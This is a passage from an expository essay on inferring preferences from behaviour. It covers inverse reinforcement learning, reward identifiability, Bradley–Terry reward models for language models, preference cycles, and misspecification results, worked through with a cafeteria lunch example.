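It also has a drawback. If she expects to take the pasta after waiting, she turns down a burrito that costs a penny for free pasta, yet she would choose the burrito if those were the only two options. A defender of Gustafsson's view can reply that these are her only two options, since she knows what she will do later. Ahmed thinks she should consider every outcome still open to her, including those she knows she will not choose.

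Ahmed's best case for this is Warren Quinn's self-torturer. Once a week for 100 weeks, a man can accept $10,000 in return for a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. He prefers each further step to stopping just before it. If he reasons backwards, he expects to accept every later offer, so he accepts the current one too. He ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen from the 101 possible outcomes. On Ahmed's definition, he must refuse at some point, even though he prefers taking one more step. Defenders of transitivity can agree that he should stop, but they blame his preferences, whereas Ahmed blames the backward reasoning.

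## Learning rewards from actions and comparisons

The party guest and the self-torturer each face a sequence of decisions in which early choices affect later ones. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from such decisions. Researchers usually model the setting as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

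Suppose the woman can leave her desk by a left corridor, which leads to the cafeteria, or a right corridor, which leads to a sandwich shop. She eats wherever she arrives and then returns to her desk. An observer sees her go left every day and wants to know which rewards would explain this. Let γ be 0.8, so a reward of 1 at lunch is worth 0.8 when she sets off.

### One choice from one menu of policies

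We can treat her behaviour as a choice from a menu of policies. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, the menu contains 4¹⁰ policies, or just over a million, not counting those that involve randomness. But an observer who watches one policy in one environment sees only one choice, however many days they watch. They can't test whether her choices fit a preference ordering, because there is no second choice that could conflict with the first. A reward of 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for every other action would explain any policy.

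Going left is optimal if

l + 0.8c ≥ r + 0.8s,

where l and r are the rewards for walking down the left and right corridors, and c and s are the rewards for eating in the cafeteria and the shop. Many values satisfy this inequality, including zero for all four. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem *degeneracy*: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, the set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. This is total indifference again, since calling a policy optimal applies only the weak standard.

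The strict standard also has a counterpart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability and never takes any other. If the woman is such an agent and always goes left, the zero reward no longer fits, because under it she would sometimes go right. But her choices don't show whether going left is better by 0.01 or by 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of such an agent reveals only which actions are optimal in each state.

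Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest *margin*. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. The rewards also need a limit, since doubling them all would double the margin. If each must lie between −1 and 1, the largest margin in the office comes from setting l and c to 1, and r and s to −1. The observer would then conclude from a single habit that the woman likes the left corridor and the cafeteria and dislikes the right corridor and the shop. Her behaviour gives no reason to prefer these rewards to the others that fit.

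### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are optimal. Neither does *potential shaping*, in which the observer picks any number Φ for each state and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. When the agent enters a state, the reward changes by γΦ of that state, and when it leaves one step later, the reward changes by −Φ. After discounting, these two amounts cancel. All that remains over the whole sequence is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

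This makes two different explanations of the woman's habit equivalent, so watching her in this building, however long, cannot show which is right. She may get a reward of 1 from walking down the left corridor, perhaps because it has a view, and nothing from lunch. Or she may get nothing from the corridor and 1.25 from eating in the cafeteria, which is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 when she leaves her desk. Setting Φ to −1.25 for the cafeteria and 0 elsewhere turns the first reward function into the second.

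Uncertain outcomes create another ambiguity. Suppose the woman could order a delivery, which arrives hot half the time and cold otherwise, but always chooses a cafeteria lunch worth 2 to her. A hot delivery and a cold one might each be worth 1, or the hot one might be worth 3 and the cold one −1. The average is 1 in both cases, so her behaviour is the same. But if 90% of deliveries arrived hot, the average would stay at 1 under the first set of values and rise to 2.6 under the second. She would switch to deliveries only under the second.

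Skalse and colleagues show that for any actions whose consequences have changed, and any expected rewards we choose for them in the new environment, there is a reward function that gives them those rewards and still fits all the old behaviour. The result requires that the reward for an action can vary with its outcome, as it does for the deliveries. This ambiguity does not matter if the observer only wants to reproduce good behaviour in the original environment, where every reward function that makes the same policies optimal is equally useful.

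That may explain why the method can work well in practice despite the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The system could recommend routes without separating drivers' reasons for preferring a road, so long as those reasons continued to favour the same roads.

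### Other environments as extra menus

Now suppose builders swap the destinations, so that the left corridor leads to the shop and the right one to the cafeteria. If the woman wanted the view, she will still go left, but if she wanted the food, she will go right. The new layout gives the observer a second menu. If she goes right, then

r + 0.8c ≥ l + 0.8s.

Adding this to the earlier inequality gives c ≥ s, so she likes eating in the cafeteria at least as much as eating in the shop. Any preference she has between the corridors must also be too small to outweigh the difference between the lunches. Setting all the rewards to zero still satisfies both inequalities.

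Observing choices in more environments can also test whether any fixed reward function explains them. Suppose the woman strictly prefers going left in both layouts. She must then prefer the left corridor itself. If she strictly prefers going right in a third layout, where both corridors lead to the cafeteria, no fixed reward function explains all three choices.

When researchers cannot observe other environments, they sometimes restrict the form of the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2018, which learns a reward and a potential function together and keeps only the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the outcome of every action is certain, the method can recover that reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. A policy trained by an imitation method failed completely,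 but with the learned reward the robot learned a new way to crawl. In the office, assuming that the reward depends only on the state would rule out any reward for the view from the corridor. That assumption is less plausible for people, who often care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment, because its choices also depend on what it expects its actions to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise good outcomes. One works for 60% of patients and the other for 40%. The AI is then used for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models can both fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions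 for these patients. In the first model, the treatment that used to be better works for 80% of them and the alternative for 20%, while in the second the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer does not know which model the AI uses, so cannot predict its choice. The paper also derives conditions under which an observer can rule out some decisions, which is easier when the new situation was already common in the original data.

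### Probing with Afriat's theorem

An observer who controls the environment can create the menus that a test requires. Vikram Krishnamurthy develops this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, mainly for radars that adapt to what they track. A drone makes a series of manoeuvres, and the observer records how the radar responds to each. Each manoeuvre acts as a list of prices α and the response as a bundle β. The radar can choose any response that satisfies α·β ≤ 1.

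By Afriat's theorem, the observer can test the responses for GARP, as with purchases, or use a linear program to look for a solution to the Afriat inequalities. For 100 manoeuvres, the program has about 10,000 constraints and 200 unknowns.

Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent maximises a reward and then looks for one, whereas Krishnamurthy first tests whether the responses fit any utility function that increases with every component, which excludes a constant one. He also keeps the whole set of utility functions that fit and uses it to set limits on what future responses could be. He argues that a single estimate is not useful because utility is ordinal.

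The method is harder to apply to people. The observer must know the exact limits on each choice and have good reason to think that more of every component is better. The agent must also respond honestly. Krishnamurthy considers how a radar could choose its responses to hide its utility function, and a person who knows that someone is studying her choices could do something similar.

### Noisy choice

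So far the woman has followed one policy exactly, but people often vary their choices. Suppose the same three dishes are on the counter every day for a year, and she takes the burrito on 70% of days, the pasta on 20% and the sushi on 10%. In 1959, Duncan Luce proposed a model in which each option x has a positive weight w(x), and the probability of choosing it from a menu is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options on the menu.

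To connect the weights to rewards, researchers usually set w(x) = exp(r(x)/σ), where r(x) is the reward and σ is the level of noise. When σ is close to zero, she almost always takes the best option. When σ is very large, she chooses almost at random. Economists call the resulting formula the *multinomial logit*, and reinforcement learning researchers call someone who follows it *Boltzmann-rational*, after a similar formula in physics. With two options it becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

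P(x over y) = exp(r(x)/σ) / [exp(r(x)/σ) + exp(r(y)/σ)].

Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives the differences between the woman's rewards:

- burrito minus pasta: σ ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25σ
- pasta minus sushi: σ ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69σ

The differences are 1.25 and 0.69 if σ is 1, and 12.5 and 6.9 if σ is 10. Both fit the record equally well, because strong preferences with careless choices produce the same behavior as mild preferences with careful choices. The observer has to assume a noise level to get reward differences. Even then, adding the same number to all three rewards wouldn't change the probabilities.

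The model does fix the ratio between the two differences, at about 1.8, but this ratio depends on the formula. Suppose the woman instead takes her favourite dish 70% of the time, her second choice 20% and her last choice 10%, no matter how strongly she prefers one to another. The record would be the same but would show only the order of the dishes. Skalse and colleagues likewise point out that Boltzmann noise reveals the sizes of reward differences in a way that many other kinds of noise do not.

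Luce's model implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available, which an observer can check on other menus. Suppose the cafeteria adds a second burrito, identical except for its wrapper. The model gives it the same weight as the original, so the woman should now choose one of the burritos on 1.4/1.7, or 82%, of days. But if she ignores wrappers, she will still choose a burrito on 70% of days.

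### Entropy and unobserved reasons

Several methods of inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same logit formula. In *maximum causal entropy* methods, the observer records the average amounts of certain features that the agent accumulates, such as cafeteria lunches or minutes of walking. The observer then picks the most random policy that matches these averages, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. Rawat and Rust explain that this policy has the logit form, also called softmax, with rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

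Under these methods, a zero reward also no longer explains every behavior. If every state has the same number of actions, an agent with zero reward should take them all equally often. A zero reward therefore fits someone who acts at random but not someone who nearly always goes left.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used a softmax model to calculate a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing a single one. The observer starts with a prior and updates it after seeing the agent's actions. This represents the uncertainty better, but more data from the same environment cannot always resolve it. If two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour there, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

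Economists had reached much the same mathematics through *dynamic discrete choice*, which they use to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new car tax. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to sequences of decisions. In these models, the person always chooses the best option, but some of her reasons are hidden from the observer. She might choose sushi on Tuesday because she had a burrito on Monday. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, her choices appear to the observer to follow softmax probabilities.

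If her sushi days have hidden reasons, an assistant that always orders the burrito will often give her something worse than she would have chosen. If they are mistakes, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, the same assistant will improve her lunches. The value of having a choice also depends on which interpretation is right. Suppose two dishes each have an average reward of zero. With hidden reasons, a menu containing both is worth σ ln 2, or about 0.69σ, because she can take whichever suits her that day. If the variation is only error, the menu is worth zero, the same as either dish alone.

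Whichever interpretation is right, the probabilities do not identify the reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, an observer has to infer 40 rewards from 30 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This fits perfectly and makes the behaviour optimal, whatever the person wanted. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a general formula for rewards that change over time. For any values the observer assigns to the states at each time, the formula gives the only reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy.

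To get a unique answer, economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. For example, in a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they wanted to find out what happened next. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice and still mispredict how people will respond to a new pricing policy. Shehab and colleagues instead look for the reward function that changes as few times as possible, and give an algorithm that finds it efficiently. Their approach is reasonable if people's goals are usually stable, but researchers cannot confirm from the observed actions that they are.

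Noisy choices in a second environment can provide some of the missing information. Suppose the woman goes left 95% of the time in the original building and 27% of the time after the builders swap the destinations. With σ = 1, the logarithms of the odds are about 3 and −1:

- (l − r) + 0.8(c − s) ≈ 3
- (l − r) − 0.8(c − s) ≈ −1

Solving these equations gives l − r ≈ 1 and c − s ≈ 2.5. She prefers the left corridor to the right one, but the difference between the lunches matters more to her. Some potential shaping is still possible, because she returns to her desk after eating in both layouts. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments can determine every reward up to a constant, if the effects of its actions differ enough between the two environments.

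### Comparing stretches of behaviour

An observer can show someone two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching what she does. Researchers have used such comparisons to train agents on tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer could learn from each kind of data with an unlimited amount of it and knowledge of how the noise worked.

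| What the observer has | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The probabilities of a softmax policy | Potential shaping, and changes across an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of any two possible stretches, including an empty one | Only rewards for steps that can never happen |
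| Comparisons of the same stretches without noise | At least the scale, and sometimes everything except the order of the rewards for single steps and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A rater who never makes mistakes will always prefer a step to doing nothing, whether its reward is 2 or 3. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model with σ = 1 will prefer the step 88% of the time if the reward is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so repeating the question often enough would reveal the reward exactly. This advantage disappears if real mistakes do not follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

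### Reward models and pooled ratings

Developers of language models often use the Bradley–Terry model to learn from raters, who see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. They fit a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to responses that raters are more likely to choose. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

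Suppose raters compare three responses, with each pair compared equally often. Response a beats b two-thirds of the time, b beats c two-thirds of the time, and c beats a two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three the same score, as it would if the raters had tossed coins. This is because the maximum-likelihood scores must predict the right number of total wins for each response. Each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, which makes half overall, and only equal scores predict this.

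The scores also depend on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compares c with a, the best fit with σ = 1 scores a above b and b above c, each by ln 2. It then predicts that a would beat c in 80% of comparisons, but the true figure is 33%.

Such a cycle need not mean that any rater is inconsistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the standard example, known as the Condorcet paradox, in which a third of the raters hold each of these rankings:

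| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | a | b | c |
| Second third | b | c | a |
| Last third | c | a | b |

Each rater has an ordering of the three responses, and her choices, taken alone, would pass any of the consistency tests. The cycle appears only when the developers pool the ratings. The reward model gives the three responses equal scores, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them.

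Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Scores cannot reproduce a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, for example, A would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, a developer can rank the responses by how many others they beat and assign scores in that order.

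Checking every group of three is enough to rule out cycles. Suppose a longer cycle has a beating b and b beating c. If c beats a, these three form a cycle. If a beats c, removing b leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

The theorem shows when a suitable reward function exists, but the Bradley–Terry fit may not find it. Suppose 51 raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, 48 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle. But if each pair is compared equally often, b wins 74% of its comparisons and a only 51%, so b gets the highest score. Some people may prefer this outcome, since almost half of the raters put a last. Either way, by choosing the Bradley–Terry model, the developers chose a particular way of combining people's preferences.

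Disagreement can cause problems even when developers compare only two responses. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, has the same form as a standard statistical model of survival times. In that model, if one response tends to get higher ratings than another, it must be more likely to exceed any given rating. A polarising response may break this rule, because it can be more likely than a bland one to get five stars and also more likely to get one star. Nagpal warns that the model will probably misestimate preferences then. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption.

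How often cycles occur depends on how varied people's rankings are. For three responses, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that if at least three raters rank the responses independently and at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This remains true if some responses are better than others, as long as the differences in their Luce weights stay within fixed limits. Real responses may differ more than this, since nearly everyone will reject a response that is clearly wrong or unreadable. A cycle among mediocre responses matters less if most raters prefer some other response to all of them.

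Another approach models the probability that each response beats each other one, without reducing them to scores. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game between two language models, each rewarded for producing the response that raters prefer. For the three-way cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if raters never split evenly between two responses, the solution mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others by majority. If one does, the fully trained model gives only that response, even if 49% of raters prefer something else.

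## Separating what people value from their mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling both rely on an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices, usually that people take the best option or that they take better options more often. But people make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead or misjudging risks. If an observer mistakes these errors for preferences, an assistant built on the results will help people repeat them.

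In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

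### One policy, many explanations

Suppose the woman at the cafeteria takes the burrito whenever it is available, and otherwise prefers to take pasta over sushi. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for burrito, pasta, sushi |
|---|---|
| Take the dish with the highest reward | 2, 1, 0 |
| Take the dish with the lowest reward | −2, −1, 0 |
| Take the first available dish on the list "burrito, pasta, sushi", whatever the rewards | 0, 0, 0 |

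The pairs predict the same choice from every menu, but they imply different actions for an assistant. The assistant should order the burrito under the first pair and the sushi under the second, and it can order any dish under the third.

The second row generalises to any planner p. There is a planner −p that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so −p with reward −R produces the same policy as p with reward R. The third row generalises too, because a planner that always outputs π fits any reward function.

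Observing the woman in more situations does not remove this ambiguity. When builders swapped the two corridors, an observer could learn whether she wanted the view or the food only by assuming that she chose the corridor that better served what she wanted. A planner that ignores rewards could also have an instruction for the new layout, and so produce the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and the ambiguity remains.

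They also apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible return. If the observer cannot rule out any reward function, then every policy an assistant might follow has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function.

### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

When several explanations fit equally well, a natural response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. They argue as follows:

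1. Take the simplest pair that fits. A program that outputs this pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π.
2. Another short addition turns the policy into a pair that nobody would accept as an account of what the person wants. One example is "follow π whatever the reward", with a reward of zero. Another is "take whatever gives the most reward right now", with a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for every other action.
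3. If the additions come to at most c bits, these degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short addition. The intended pair and its reversal therefore differ in length by at most c bits.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small, and leave how small to intuition.

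Even a small c can matter, because a common simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit. If the perverse pair needed ten more bits than the intended pair, it would be about a thousand times less likely under that prior. But the proof does not establish which pair is shorter.

The degenerate pairs are a bigger threat if the intended pair is much longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. An acceptable account of a person's biases has to include their sizes. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine which part of such a pattern is a mistake, so the intended pair must contain information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann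 also point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating values from mistakes and have not found one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time does not penalise the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The proof for the other degenerate pairs needs planners that can read the reward function's program, not just the values it produces. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial component. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs described above, but not a mixture that ignores rewards in some states and greedily follows made-up rewards in the others.

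### What the theorems on choice functions assume

The theorems on choice functions avoid this problem by assuming that the planner chooses a best option. This leaves only the ordering unknown, and a record of choices can rule out every ordering.

If an ordering strictly rationalises a record of choices, the record also fits someone who ranks the options in reverse and always chooses exactly the worst ones. An observer can therefore use Richter's theorem to tell whether choices follow a ranking, but has to assume that the person likes the options at the top.

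If the observer assumes a dominance order in which the woman prefers £20 to £10, and sees her take the £20, they can rule out that she is choosing the worst option. This conclusion depends on an assumption about her values, and it does not rule out a planner that ignores them.

If the record fails the test, the observer must change the planner, let the ordering vary, or treat some choices as errors. Two alternative planners, limited attention and shortlisting, lead to different conclusions about the woman's lunches.

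### When the assumed planner is wrong

Any practical method has to assume some planner, and no simple planner describes people exactly, so it matters how much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred rewards.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) covers the three usual models of behavior, assuming unlimited data. It shows when the inferred reward function must have the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it must rank all policies in the same order.

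- *Optimal choice.* If the observer assumes that people choose optimally, no departure from the assumed model is safe, even if the observer only wants to recover the optimal policies.
- *Boltzmann choice.* The inferred rewards have the right optimal policies exactly when the person takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. They rank all policies correctly only if the model is wrong about nothing except the level of noise.
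- *Maximum causal entropy.* The ranking of all policies is again safe only from errors in the noise parameter.

A model can meet one of the two goals without meeting the other. In the year of lunches, the woman took the burrito on 70% of days, the pasta on 20% and the sushi on 10%. If the burrito is her favourite, the Boltzmann model correctly ranks it first, but it places the pasta only about 36% of the way from sushi to burrito. Under the model, a coin toss between sushi and burrito is therefore better than pasta for certain. If the pasta is actually 80% of the way from sushi to burrito, an assistant that relies on the model will toss the coin when she would rather have the pasta.

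Almost any model also needs the right discount factor and the right beliefs about what actions do. Suppose the left corridor has a view worth 1 more to the woman than the right corridor's, while the sandwich shop on the right serves a lunch worth 1.6 more than the cafeteria's. With a discount factor of 0.8, the difference between the lunches is worth 1.28 when she sets off, so she should go right. But if she is impatient and discounts at 0.5, the difference is worth only 0.8 and she goes left. An observer who assumes 0.8 will conclude that the shop's lunch is worth at most 1.25 more to her, and an assistant using this estimate will keep sending her left.

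In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would usually give a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that there is no such guarantee. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for errors about what actions do. (The result for discounting assumes only that actions have some effect on what happens next.)

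This happens because large rewards can almost cancel. Suppose a walk to the cafeteria is worth 1 to the woman, lunch there is worth 0, and staying at her desk is worth 0. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.8, a walk worth 1,601 and a lunch worth −2,000 would explain her behaviour equally well, because 1,601 − 0.8 × 2,000 = 1. But if her discount factor is really 0.801, those rewards add up to −1, so she should stay at her desk. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might remove such cases, provided the true one is still allowed.

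They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can produce almost maximal errors in the reward function, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards. If the burrito is worth 0.001 more than the pasta, a Boltzmann chooser with a noise level of 1 takes it 50.025% of the time. If it is worth 0.001 less, she takes it 49.975% of the time. The two rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, though confusing them would hardly matter to her. The result is less alarming than it first appears because the measure ignores how small the difference in value is.

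### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. They begin with a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Yet the squared error in the reward parameters inferred for this person exceeds half its largest possible value. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

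Their positive result assumes that exactly one set of reward parameters fits best and that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in those parameters. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward increases further. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

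where c measures how strong the log-concavity is. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error. For a person who discounts too heavily, the divergence itself is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor.

Hong and colleagues used a video game in which players land a spacecraft to test how assumptions about people's mistakes affect estimates of what they want. They trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model of their play from near-optimal towards the imitation policy.

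These findings are consistent with Skalse and Abate, who allow many reward functions to fit equally well and compare them by how they rank policies. They object that two sets of parameters that are close together can rank policies in opposite orders, and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. The experiments by Hong and colleagues each estimated a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's argument relies on. The experiments are good evidence that rewards can be learned for narrow tasks, but weak evidence that everything a person cares about can be learned this way.

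Mistakes can be informative if the observer knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which irrational behaviour sometimes helped reward inference and sometimes hindered it. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

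### When the assumed menu is wrong

An observer can also have the right model of how a person chooses but be wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts. Models of limited attention allow for overlooked options, but most methods of reward inference do not.

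Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing the best available route across grids containing lava, and a robot that inferred the people's rewards from those choices but was wrong about which routes were available. They measured how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct set of routes. A negative number means the robot performed better with the wrong set.

| How the robot's menu differed from the person's | Best route | Average loss |
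|---|---|---|
| It left out some of her routes | On both menus | 0.04 |
| It included extra routes | On both menus | −0.04 |
| It did both | On both menus | −0.001 |
| It included extra routes | Only on the robot's menu | 0.228 |
| It did both | Only on the robot's menu | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so assuming the wrong menu usually did no harm. The large average in the last row came from a few very large losses. Suppose the burrito and pasta have sold out, and the woman takes sushi because the only alternative is a soup she dislikes even more. If her colleague thinks she chose from burrito, pasta and sushi, he infers that sushi is her favourite of the three, when it is actually her least favourite.

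Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either menu and the robot's menu and hers were just as likely to be swapped, because the errors then cancel on average. Real errors are rarely so symmetrical, because people tend to overlook the same kinds of options. When the researchers simulated people who considered only routes ending at the goal, the best route was missing from their menu and the robot learned badly wrong rewards.

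They suggest giving the robot a large menu, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. That wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's menu was already too large.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals from cases where the observer already knows those goals. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 by training a network to imitate the planner, then searching for the reward function that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it predicts rewards directly from behaviour without modelling the planner.

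As the training data grow, the predicted rewards provably converge to the probability-weighted average of the rewards that remain possible given the behaviour. An assistant that maximises this average earns the highest expected return available from that evidence. The theorem requires a network that can represent the right answer, training that finds the best fit, labelled states from every part of the environment, and behaviour in use that comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training.

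In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where it wanted an object to go, without picking anything up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures, and a new policy trained on those rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked when arms reached for systematically wrong places, as long as the error could be undone and the training examples revealed it.

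The harder task, pick-and-place, needed a lot of training data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, and demonstrations that circled the wrong place, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

For people, the harder problem is finding a source of known rewards. A researcher can ask someone to stack boxes and treat that as her goal, but she may plan differently when she pursues goals of her own. For example, someone who follows instructions carefully in a laboratory may still eat lunch out of habit. To use the method on her everyday choices, the researcher has to assume that her planner is the same in both settings, and cannot confirm this from her behaviour without independent knowledge of what she wants.

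### People who are still learning

A new employee may try every dish in the cafeteria before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that such a person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time.

An observer can then do almost as well as she does by guessing each day that yesterday's dish is her favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret over 100 lunches is at most 10, the observer's total regret is at most 11. With several states, the observer remembers her last action in each one, and the extra regret is at most the number of states.

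But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function. The proof considers someone who takes the burrito every day. She has no regret whether the burrito is much better than everything else or all the dishes are equally good. Since she behaves the same way in both cases, any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them, and observing more lunches will not correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can infer more from a learner who makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates of the rewards. If these estimates approach the truth fast enough, an observer who knows how noisy her choices are can work out the rewards from how often she has chosen each option, though only up to a constant. The observer's average error also tends to zero, provided that no option becomes vanishingly rare. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that an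 observer can also match her choice probabilities at the rate they hope for.

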